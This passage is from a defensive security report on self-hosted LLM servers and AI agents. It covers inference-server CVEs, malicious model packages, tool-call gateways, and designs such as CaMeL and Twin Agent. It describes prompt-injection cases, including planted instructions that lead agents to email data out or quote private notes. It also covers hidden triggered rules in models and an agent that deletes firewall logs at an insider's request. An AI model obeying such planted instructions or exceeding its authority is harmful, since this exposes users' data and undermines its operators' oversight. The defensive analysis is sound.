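Attackers have already used such a flaw against NEAR AI, a company that sells private AI. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited SGLang in November to run code on one of its model servers and from there reached other internal systems. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents. The logs exposed two customers' API keys.

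On 8 November the intruder could also have read requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode. That mode uses confidential computing, but SGLang ran inside the protected area and had to read the prompts to answer them, so an attacker who controlled SGLang could read them.

Two days later, NEAR AI had still not named the affected versions or an official fix, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). NEAR AI reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests that the flaw was new. If so, even a fully updated server would have been vulnerable, and only limits on who could reach the server and what it could reach would have reduced the damage.

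### Code inside the model package

An attacker who cannot reach the server may still get code onto it by publishing a model that the enterprise downloads. The oldest method is to use a weight file in Pickle format, whose instructions for rebuilding objects can call any function available to the program, including one that starts a shell. In one of the six SGLang flaws that CERT/CC reported, the server could fall back to unsafe Pickle loading for certain weight files.

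Some packages also contain Python files because the model has an unusual design that the server doesn't support by itself. Servers usually run this custom code only if the operator agrees, through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. But several versions ignored a refusal:

- The Nixpkgs Security Tracker records that vLLM 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 could run a package's code at startup without checking the setting. The attacker did not need access to the server's API.
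- NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* records that two of vLLM's own files kept the setting switched on for parts of some models until version 0.18.0.
- SGLang, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE History*, could respond to one kind of tokenizer by loading it again with the setting switched on, and wrote nothing to the log. The entry calls the flaw difficult to exploit.

NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a related mistake. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM relied on a type of check that Python skips in optimised mode, so a malicious model could run code on servers using that mode. Given this record, it is safer to delete Python files from a package before it reaches the server. A model that needs them will then fail to load, and somebody can review the code before restoring it.

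Chat templates are easier to overlook. A chat template is a small program in the model package, written in a language called Jinja, that puts conversations into the layout the model uses, with markers that show who is speaking. CERT/CC's *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution* warned in April that SGLang's function for ranking documents ran templates without a sandbox, so an attacker could use a malicious template to take over the server. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. The Hacker News (2026) notes that vLLM and the Python package for llama.cpp had already fixed similar flaws.

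#### Formats, checksums and signatures

Enterprises commonly rely on three precautions against tampered packages. Each answers a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

| Precaution | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A data-only format such as safetensors | Reading the weights does not run code stored with them | Templates, Python files and the rest of the package; bugs in the program that reads the file |
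| A matching checksum | The file is identical to the one from which somebody computed the checksum | Whether that original file was safe |
| A valid signature | Someone with a particular private key signed this exact file | Whether the signer is trustworthy, and whether somebody has stolen the key |

Safetensors stores a description of each array followed by its numbers, so the file contains no instructions to execute. Converting an old Pickle file to safetensors is worthwhile, but the conversion has to load the untrusted file, so it should run on an isolated machine.

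A checksum from the same page as the download protects mainly against transmission errors, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the checksum too. A checksum is more useful if the enterprise gets it through another channel, or records its own after reviewing a package and uses it to detect later changes. A signature is stronger as long as the enterprise obtained the signer's public key from a reliable source. Neither checksums nor signatures can detect a backdoor trained into the weights.

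The approved package can also change after it arrives. vLLM keeps compiled code and other files in a cache folder and loads them without checking their integrity. Anyone who can write to that folder may be able to run code with the server's permissions, so only the server's account should have write access.

### After the server is compromised

Single tenancy and blocked egress still limit some attacks on the server, but by different amounts.

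| Attack | What single tenancy contributes | What blocked egress contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a route without a key | The provider's other customers are not on the same server; employees and intruders may still reach it | Nothing, because the answer returns on the caller's own connection |
| Someone runs code through a flaw in the server | The attacker finds no other customer's prompts, but can read all of the enterprise's | The server cannot connect to the attacker or download more tools |
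| A malicious package runs code when it loads | Other customers are safe; the enterprise gains little | The code cannot send data out or receive orders over the internet |
| Someone overloads the server | Other customers cannot cause it | Nothing |

Blocked egress helps most against a malicious package. The attacker has no connection to the server, so the package's code has to open one, which the firewall blocks. The code can still delete files or alter the model's answers.

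An attacker who takes control of the server over the network can put stolen data in its replies, because firewalls normally let a server reply to requests they have admitted. If the server is open to the internet, the data leaves immediately. If only internal machines can reach it, the attacker must also control one of them and find a way out from there.

NEAR AI hasn't explained how its intruder moved from the model server to other systems, but an egress rule that also covered internal machines would probably have made that movement harder.

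#### Stealing fine-tuned weights

Anyone can download the original open-weight model, so a thief would mainly want what the company added by training it on its own contracts, code or customer records. The thief could use the trained model to compete with the company, or try to make the model repeat passages from the training data.

How long the theft takes depends on the size of the file. For N parameters stored in b bytes each, over a connection that carries r bits per second,

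t = 8Nb / r seconds

A fully fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. An adapter, which many companies train instead, might have 100 million parameters and take up 200 MB.

| Stolen file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| Adapter, 200 MB | 1.6 seconds | 27 minutes |

Text answers need little bandwidth, so an administrator can limit how fast the server sends data to each client without annoying users. The limit has to be on the proxy or a firewall, where an attacker who controls the model server can't remove it. It would give the security team days to notice the theft of a full model, but only minutes to notice the theft of a much smaller adapter, which is all the thief needs because the base model is public.

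The SGLang flaw that lets a caller copy the model's weights affects versions up to and including 0.5.15, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026). The server sends the weights through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, rather than in an ordinary web response. A firewall that admits only the main web port and blocks outgoing connections should therefore prevent the transfer. An API key and a proxy that hides the two routes involved would stop the request earlier.

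### Getting patches into a sealed server

If the bank sealed a server with vLLM 0.13.0 and never updated it, the server would now have six of the vLLM flaws described above, although some apply only to particular setups, such as those running a video model. Upgrading to version 0.22.0 would fix five of them, and 0.25.0 would fix the sixth.

Upgrading can introduce new flaws. SGLang 0.5.10 fixed the deserialisation flaw in the table but was also the first version with the code-injection flaw that OffSeq lists. The llama.cpp flaw does not affect builds older than b11450. Someone has to read the advisories for each component, including the proxy, graphics drivers and container tools, and decide which version to bring in. The Hacker News' *10-Year-Old NGINX HTTP/2 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code on Servers* (2026) reports five severe flaws fixed in November in nginx, the web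 server that Chaudary used as the proxy for his allowlist. A flaw in the graphics drivers or container tools can let one tenant break into another's machine.

If fixes appear at random times, and the bank imports updates every I days after d days of testing, a fix waits on average

I/2 + d days

With monthly imports and five days of testing, a fix takes about 20 days on average to reach the server. Weekly imports cut the average to 8.5 days. Both are too slow for a flaw that attackers are already using, so the bank also needs an emergency route with shorter testing. When no fix exists, as with LMCache in October, the bank can switch off the affected component or restrict who can reach it.

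A workable import process for the bank might run as follows:

1. A machine outside the sealed network downloads the chosen version and everything it depends on.
2. Staff verify the signatures, or compare the checksums with a second source, and scan the files for known malware.
3. A test server with no secrets and no internet access installs the update. Staff rerun the network probes and a set of typical questions, since an update can change default settings as well as the model's answers.
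4. A second person approves the update and signs it with the bank's own key.
5. The sealed server installs only files with that signature, from an internal store that it can read but not change. The previous version stays available in case the new one fails.

New models, adapters and chat templates should go through the same process, because they can carry code too.

Anyone who controls the import process can run code on every sealed server at once, which makes the process a better target than any single server. The bank should therefore keep its signing key off the machine that downloads files and block that machine from opening connections into the sealed network. No one person should be able to both prepare and approve an import, even in an emergency.

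The import route can also carry data out. For example, someone could copy a customer database onto the USB drive that brought in a patch. To prevent this, the bank can use a one-way network link, whose hardware physically transmits in only one direction, or keep drives that have entered the sealed area from leaving it.

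## Which further controls cover the gaps, and what do they cost?

A firewall controls where a server's traffic can go, but it can't be used to distinguish a refund the bank wants from one the bank doesn't want. That check has to happen after the model generates a tool call and before the call reaches a database, mailbox or repository. Matsuoka prefers controls at this point to controls inside the model, because ordinary software can reliably check whether an account may delete a particular file.

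Controls that depend on a model's judgement also tend to fail once attackers adapt to them. Matsuoka cites Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve, although the papers introducing many of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

### From a proposed call to an executed action

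Suppose the bank's assistant finds a stuck payment batch and generates a call to resubmit it. The bank has put a gateway, a separate program that checks every tool call, between the harness and the payments system.

1. The harness sends the call to the gateway. It has no other route to the payments system and cannot change the gateway's rules.
2. The gateway identifies the agent and the employee it is working for. It takes both identities from the login session, because the model could write any name into the call.
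3. The gateway compares the operation, its destination, its arguments and the agent's recent activity with a written policy. It refuses anything that the policy doesn't allow.
4. The policy requires human approval here because a payment is hard to reverse. The gateway shows an employee the batch number, the merchants, the total and any earlier payment for the same batch.
5. If the employee approves, the gateway obtains a credential that works only for this operation and expires within minutes. The gateway uses the credential itself and never passes it to the harness, so it cannot end up in a prompt.
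6. The payments system checks the credential and resubmits the batch.
7. The gateway records the call, the decision and the result in a log that the agent cannot change. If it refuses a call, it also alerts the security team.

The assistant's rights in any session are the overlap of three sets:

P = P_agent ∩ P_user ∩ P_task

The assistant may take an action only if its own permissions and the employee's both allow it and the current task needs it. An analyst who cannot open salary records therefore cannot get them through an assistant that also serves the personnel department.

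The gateway has to check every call, not just the start of a session. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent with broad access approved at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the old approval to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

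| Control | Leak condition or internal harm it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call gateway | Authority to act, and the path out if it checks destinations; deleted or altered records | Somebody has to write and maintain rules for every tool |
| Short-lived credentials outside the prompt | Access to a secret, because the model has no password to leak; movement to other machines | The service that issues them needs strong protection |
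| Access limited to the requesting user | Access to a secret; disclosure to colleagues | No answers that draw on records the user cannot open |
| Separating the reader from the actor | A trigger in untrusted text can no longer directly add an action | Some tasks fail, and the model runs more often |
| Human approval | Authority to act; irreversible payments, deletions and publications | Delay and staff time |
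| Protected backups | No leak condition; lasting damage to data | Storage, and regular practice at restoring |
| Alerts on blocked calls | No leak condition directly; repeated attempts | False alarms that somebody has to read |

### Limits of the individual controls

A gateway works only if every action passes through it. Matsuoka's list of paths to check includes alternative names for a tool, shell commands, background hooks, retries and changes to configuration files. The shell is the hardest to control, because one command can start a script that does almost anything. A rule that forbids a deletion command won't stop a Python program from deleting the same files. It is better to let the agent run any command in a disposable sandbox and use the gateway to control what leaves it.

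The gateway also cannot detect a wrong value that looks valid. If an agent is allowed to update supplier records, a policy can limit it to five changes an hour and require approval for new bank account numbers. But somebody still has to phone the supplier to check that a new number is right.

Human approval works only if requests are rare enough for people to read them. An agent that makes 2,000 tool calls a day would need almost 17 hours of approvals at 30 seconds each. If only 2 percent of the calls are hard to reverse, and only those need approval, the work takes 20 minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records.

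Requests to delete logs need approval too. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs, along with the evidence in them.

Access to backups should require credentials that no agent holds. Matsuoka recommends keeping backup versions that nobody can alter, with at least one copy offline or under separate administration. The bank also has to keep them for longer than it usually takes to notice altered records. For agent memory and search indexes, Matsuoka advises rebuilding from records whose origin is known instead of restoring a saved copy. Before restoring or rebuilding anything, the bank should revoke the agents' credentials, block outbound traffic and make shared storage read-only, which stops further damage even while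 the cause is unknown.

Alerts on refused calls can reveal an attack that doesn't show in the model's answer. But coding agents cause many harmless refusals, such as when they try to install packages nobody asked for. The security team could review routine refusals once a day and get immediate alerts only for destructive operations and unfamiliar destinations. After such an alert, the gateway can automatically reduce the agent's permissions until someone has reviewed the alert.

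### Separating the reader from the actor

Prompt injection works because the same model reads a stranger's text and chooses the next action. The dual-LLM pattern, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, gives these jobs to two models. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on it. If an employee asks for a summary of this week's complaints to be sent to a colleague called Julie, CaMeL works as follows:

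1. A planning model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but no complaints. It writes a short program that fetches the complaints, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the complaints in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the complaints and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before it sends the message, it checks a policy, such as whether Julie may read the complaints.

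A complaint that contains an instruction to email everything to a stranger can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add an email step to a program the planning model has already written. If that program has more than one branch, the complaint can still influence which one runs.

Separation alone does not stop private data from leaving in a message that the plan sends anyway. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent that answers an email and can read private notes. A malicious email gets the quarantined model to quote the notes in its reply, and the plan sends the reply as intended. To prevent this, the interpreter can tag the notes and every answer the quarantined model produces from them as private, and a monitor can then block the reply. But the monitor also blocks harmless replies based on the notes, because the tag covers the whole answer. Tags don't stop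 every leak, either. If the program sends a 1 when the private answer is yes and a 0 when it is no, neither digit carries a tag, but the receiver learns the answer.

The protection can also fail when agents pass text to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three agents protected by CaMeL were asked to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the coordinating agent's orders to the messaging agent, which sent Julie the summary but also emailed it to an outside address. The researchers' remedy gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

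#### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested each of five models on 949 attack cases. Without CaMeL, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded on average. With ordinary CaMeL in each agent, the rate fell to 0.2 percent, and all the attacks that still succeeded had crossed from one agent to another. With the separate inputs, the rate fell to zero.

They measured the completion rate on 112 professional tasks without attacks. CaMeL lowered it by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate inputs lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. They configured no data policies, so these losses exclude any work that such policies would block.

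*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob et al., 2026) tests a looser form of separation between two agents: a reader that sees everything but cannot act, and an actor that never sees the untrusted text, such as a customer's bug report. Before each step, the reader may send the actor a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test, and a detector screens each hint for injections. The design relies on the observation that attacks on the newest models tend to need long texts.

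| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | No separation | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Separation without any hints | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| Office, banking and travel tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No separation | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer-management and finance tasks, GPT-5.2 | No separation | 95.0% | 10.0% |
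| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |

Because these attacks were not designed to beat Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues also used an automated system to write malicious hints, and added an instruction to the bug report telling the reader to copy them out, which it did every time. In full runs, the actor carried out the attack in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7 percent. Repeating those 11 cases five times each produced no further successes, so Twin Agent's failures seem partly random. An attacker who can keep trying is still a threat. If each attempt has an independent 4.7 percent chance, fifteen bug reports give the attacker about an even chance of at least one success.

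None of these tests used an open-weight model. How much performance CaMeL loses depends heavily on how well the model plans and writes code, so an enterprise needs to measure the loss with its own model and tasks.

### Are these designs too restrictive?

The case against strict separation is strongest for open-ended work. A programmer looking for a bug reads an error message, forms a guess, runs a test and changes course. An agent that has to write its plan before it reads anything cannot work this way. Hu and colleagues make this argument, and in their office tests CaMeL completed half as many tasks as an agent without protection. CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, because the planning model has to write a program for data it has not seen.

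Matsuoka warns that staff will disable or bypass a control that blocks most legitimate work, or grant broad exceptions to it. He cites research on AgentWorm, an experimental attack that spreads between agents through their messages. A sandbox completely prevented full infection, but none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read enabled it.

GPT-5.5, a strong model, resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on that benchmark adding CaMeL would reduce the number of tasks it finishes without stopping any more attacks.

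The figures somewhat overstate the loss in performance, though. The software-repair agent scored zero because the strict design gave it no information from the report of the bug it was supposed to fix. In the office tests, Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten, which lowered its score from about 35 percent to 30.9. They also used an older, smaller model, and CaMeL lowers the strongest models' scores much less. GPT-5.5's perfect result came from a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in large-scale tests.

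Twin Agent shows that a design can preserve most function if it lets a little information through. It costs about twice as much to run in the software tests and, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, offers no formal guarantee. An enterprise whose own processors are idle half the time may barely notice the extra computing. Some kinds of work can still lose substantial function. The completion rate on Slack tasks was 66.7 percent with Twin Agent and 90.5 percent without it.

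An enterprise can also limit separation to the tasks that need it. An agent gains little from separation if it reads only documents the bank wrote, or if it reads outside text but can only display an answer. CaMeL suits repetitive jobs that combine outside text with the authority to act, such as sorting complaints or processing invoices, because the steps are known beforehand. A disposable sandbox with human review is usually a better trade-off for debugging.

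### The smallest sets of controls that close every path

An enterprise that cannot afford every control needs to know which combinations are enough. Matsuoka works this out for an extreme case, in which many agents destroy data and the company cannot recover. All versions of this attack share a core of six conditions:

C = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U

A hidden rule is present (I), it survives until needed (D), something triggers it (T), the agent has authority to act (A), an important target is within its reach (W), and recovery fails (U). The attack also has to reach many agents, which can happen in three ways:

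Q_pre = C ∧ R_I ∧ R_T

Q_seed = C ∧ R_S ∧ R_T

Q_worm = C ∧ R_P

In Q_pre, a widely used model or extension already contains the rule (R_I), and a later message that reaches many agents triggers it (R_T). In Q_seed, the rule is added after installation, for example through shared memory (R_S), and a message triggers it. In Q_worm, agents pass the attack to one another (R_P).

An attack through the release route has nearly succeeded. In July 2025 an official version of Amazon's Q coding extension included an attacker's instruction to delete local files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the instruction from running.

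A cut set is a group of conditions that, if the defender prevents all of them, leaves no path open. It is minimal if dropping any condition would leave a path open. Each of the six core conditions is a minimal cut set by itself. If the defender can't reliably prevent any of the six, the remaining minimal cut sets are {R_T, R_P} and {R_I, R_S, R_P}.

Suppose all the bank's agents read a shared mailbox, and a trigger can reach many of them at once only through outside email that they read automatically. If the bank stops this automatic reading, it removes R_T and so closes Q_pre and Q_seed. An infected agent could still pass the instruction on through tickets, so the bank also has to stop agents from acting on text that other agents wrote, which closes the third path, Q_worm. Signing every model and extension would not replace this second measure, because Q_worm doesn't depend on the original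 release.

A gateway that blocks all bulk deletions would achieve the same result on its own by removing A, and it is the simpler choice if every deletion passes through it. Protected backups also work on their own by removing U, but they only keep the damage from becoming permanent. Preventing I, D or T is much less certain because it requires finding a hidden rule or recognising its trigger.

The same method works for leaks. If an assistant can send data out by web search or by email, the path out is

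E = E_search ∨ E_email

where ∨ means "or". Blocking search leaves email open, so the bank has to control both. Keeping confidential data away from the assistant closes both paths at once. This is the logic behind Matsuoka's rule that no single run of an agent should combine unrestricted access to secrets with unrestricted ways to send data out.

With a minimal set of controls, a single faulty control leaves an attack path open. Matsuoka's example of a well-protected network therefore blocks every path in at least two places. If two controls fail independently, each in 5 percent of attacks, both fail in 0.25 percent. Their failures are not independent if one administrator's password can switch off both controls.

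### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. NIST is not an author, but the guidance refers readers to NIST's AI risk framework and its zero-trust architecture, an approach that does not trust a program just because it is inside the company network.

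The guidance applies to agents wherever their models run. Isolation is one item on a long list, and most of the rest concerns what an agent may do inside the network:

- Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, and a central service checks its authority for each request.
- Agents get temporary credentials for powerful actions and cannot change their own privileges.
- Separate agents coordinate, read and act, with clear limits on what passes between them.
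- Operators keep logs that the agents cannot write to, and can return a system to an earlier, working state.
- Access and autonomy grow in stages, and shrink again after failures.

In May, Britain's NCSC told organisations to give agents the least access for the shortest time, according to New Business. DIGIT reports that the NCSC considers an agent unready for use if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. The NCSC issued further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* calls this advice interim, with formal guidance still in preparation. The NCSC asks organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose its controls. Organisations should not rely on safeguards built into the model, according to Heaton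 (2026) in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that they should also be able to shut an agent down at once.

The joint guidance lists dozens of measures without ranking them or estimating their cost, which makes it hard for a small security team to use. Some of the measures are also weaker than they look. For example, the guidance suggests having several agents agree before a moderately risky action, but one injection may mislead them all if they run on the same weights and read the same malicious email.

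The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. This is a harder problem for self-hosting enterprises, because many of them host their own models to protect sensitive data, and running the model in-house doesn't satisfy the advice. An enterprise that gives agents sensitive data anyway should at least separate the agents that can read it from the agents that can take actions.

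### Three deployments

The bank could apply these controls to three assistants that run on the same weights.

| | Chat-only summariser | Document assistant with search | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted channels | The answer on the employee's screen | The answer, internal document search, and web search before any internal document is open | An internal package mirror, its own branch of one repository, and comments on its assigned ticket |
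| Main controls | No tools, credentials or stored memory; review before a summary leaves the bank | The employee's own document permissions; no web access after the first internal document | Disposable sandbox, gateway, builds without secrets, human review and protected backups |
| Remaining risk | A misleading summary, or text that somebody carries out | A secret in the employee's question, or an answer slanted by a malicious page | A subtle flaw that passes review, or data hidden in code |
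| Lost function | It cannot fetch documents or remember earlier work | It cannot look up on the web what it has just read in a confidential file | It cannot install unapproved packages, browse the web or release its own code |

#### The summariser

The summariser needs few controls because it can only write text. The main danger is that an employee trusts a bad summary. A supplier could hide an instruction in a contract for the model to leave out the penalty clause. The summary page can show the source passage beside each statement, which exposes invented claims but not omissions, so somebody still has to read the original of any contract that matters. The page should also display links as plain text.

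#### The document assistant

Suppose an employee asks how a new capital rule affects the bank's expansion plan. The harness first sends the employee's own question to the web search provider and retrieves pages about the rule. It then opens the internal plan with the employee's permissions, and the gateway blocks web access for the rest of the session. If one of the pages contains a prompt injection, the model may have the injected instruction and the plan in the same prompt, but it has no tool that can send the plan out.

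This works only if the next session starts with no memory of the plan. The bank should also turn off automatic link previews, the route that Lan and colleagues used in their attacks.

This is inconvenient when the plan mentions an unfamiliar financial product, because the assistant can't look it up. The employee has to open a new session and type the question, so the employee decides what the search provider learns. A local copy of public regulations would make many of these searches unnecessary. The employee could still paste a confidential paragraph into the search question, and a filter for known secrets would only sometimes catch it.

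#### The coding agent

The coding agent runs commands and reads tickets that may contain strangers' text, so the bank has to assume that a prompt injection will sometimes succeed. The agent works on a copy of the repository in a sandbox that the bank deletes after each task. The gateway lets the agent push only to its own branch. The build system compiles that branch on a machine with no passwords or internet access, and a developer other than the one who assigned the task reviews every changed line.

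The agent must not be able to change its own startup files, instructions or permissions. Matsuoka describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware from May 2026 that spread through about 323 npm packages and added a command to the settings of coding agents. The command ran at the start of every session, so clearing the conversation or replacing the model would not have removed it. At the bank, any change to such a file should need separate approval.

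Twin Agent could add another layer, since its acting agent never reads the ticket. But that agent reads the repository, so an instruction already copied into a notes file there would still reach it. The attacks in Hu and colleagues' software tests also had obvious goals, either deleting a file or writing a secret code to a new one. Nobody has shown that the design would stop an agent from slightly weakening a login check.

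Review is therefore the most important control here and also the most expensive. If the agent produces 30 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to read, review takes ten hours of developers' time a day. The bank can save time by asking for smaller changes and running automated security tests first, but a person must still carefully read code that handles logins, payments or permissions. If the bank cannot spare those hours, it should give the agent fewer tasks instead of letting it approve its own work.
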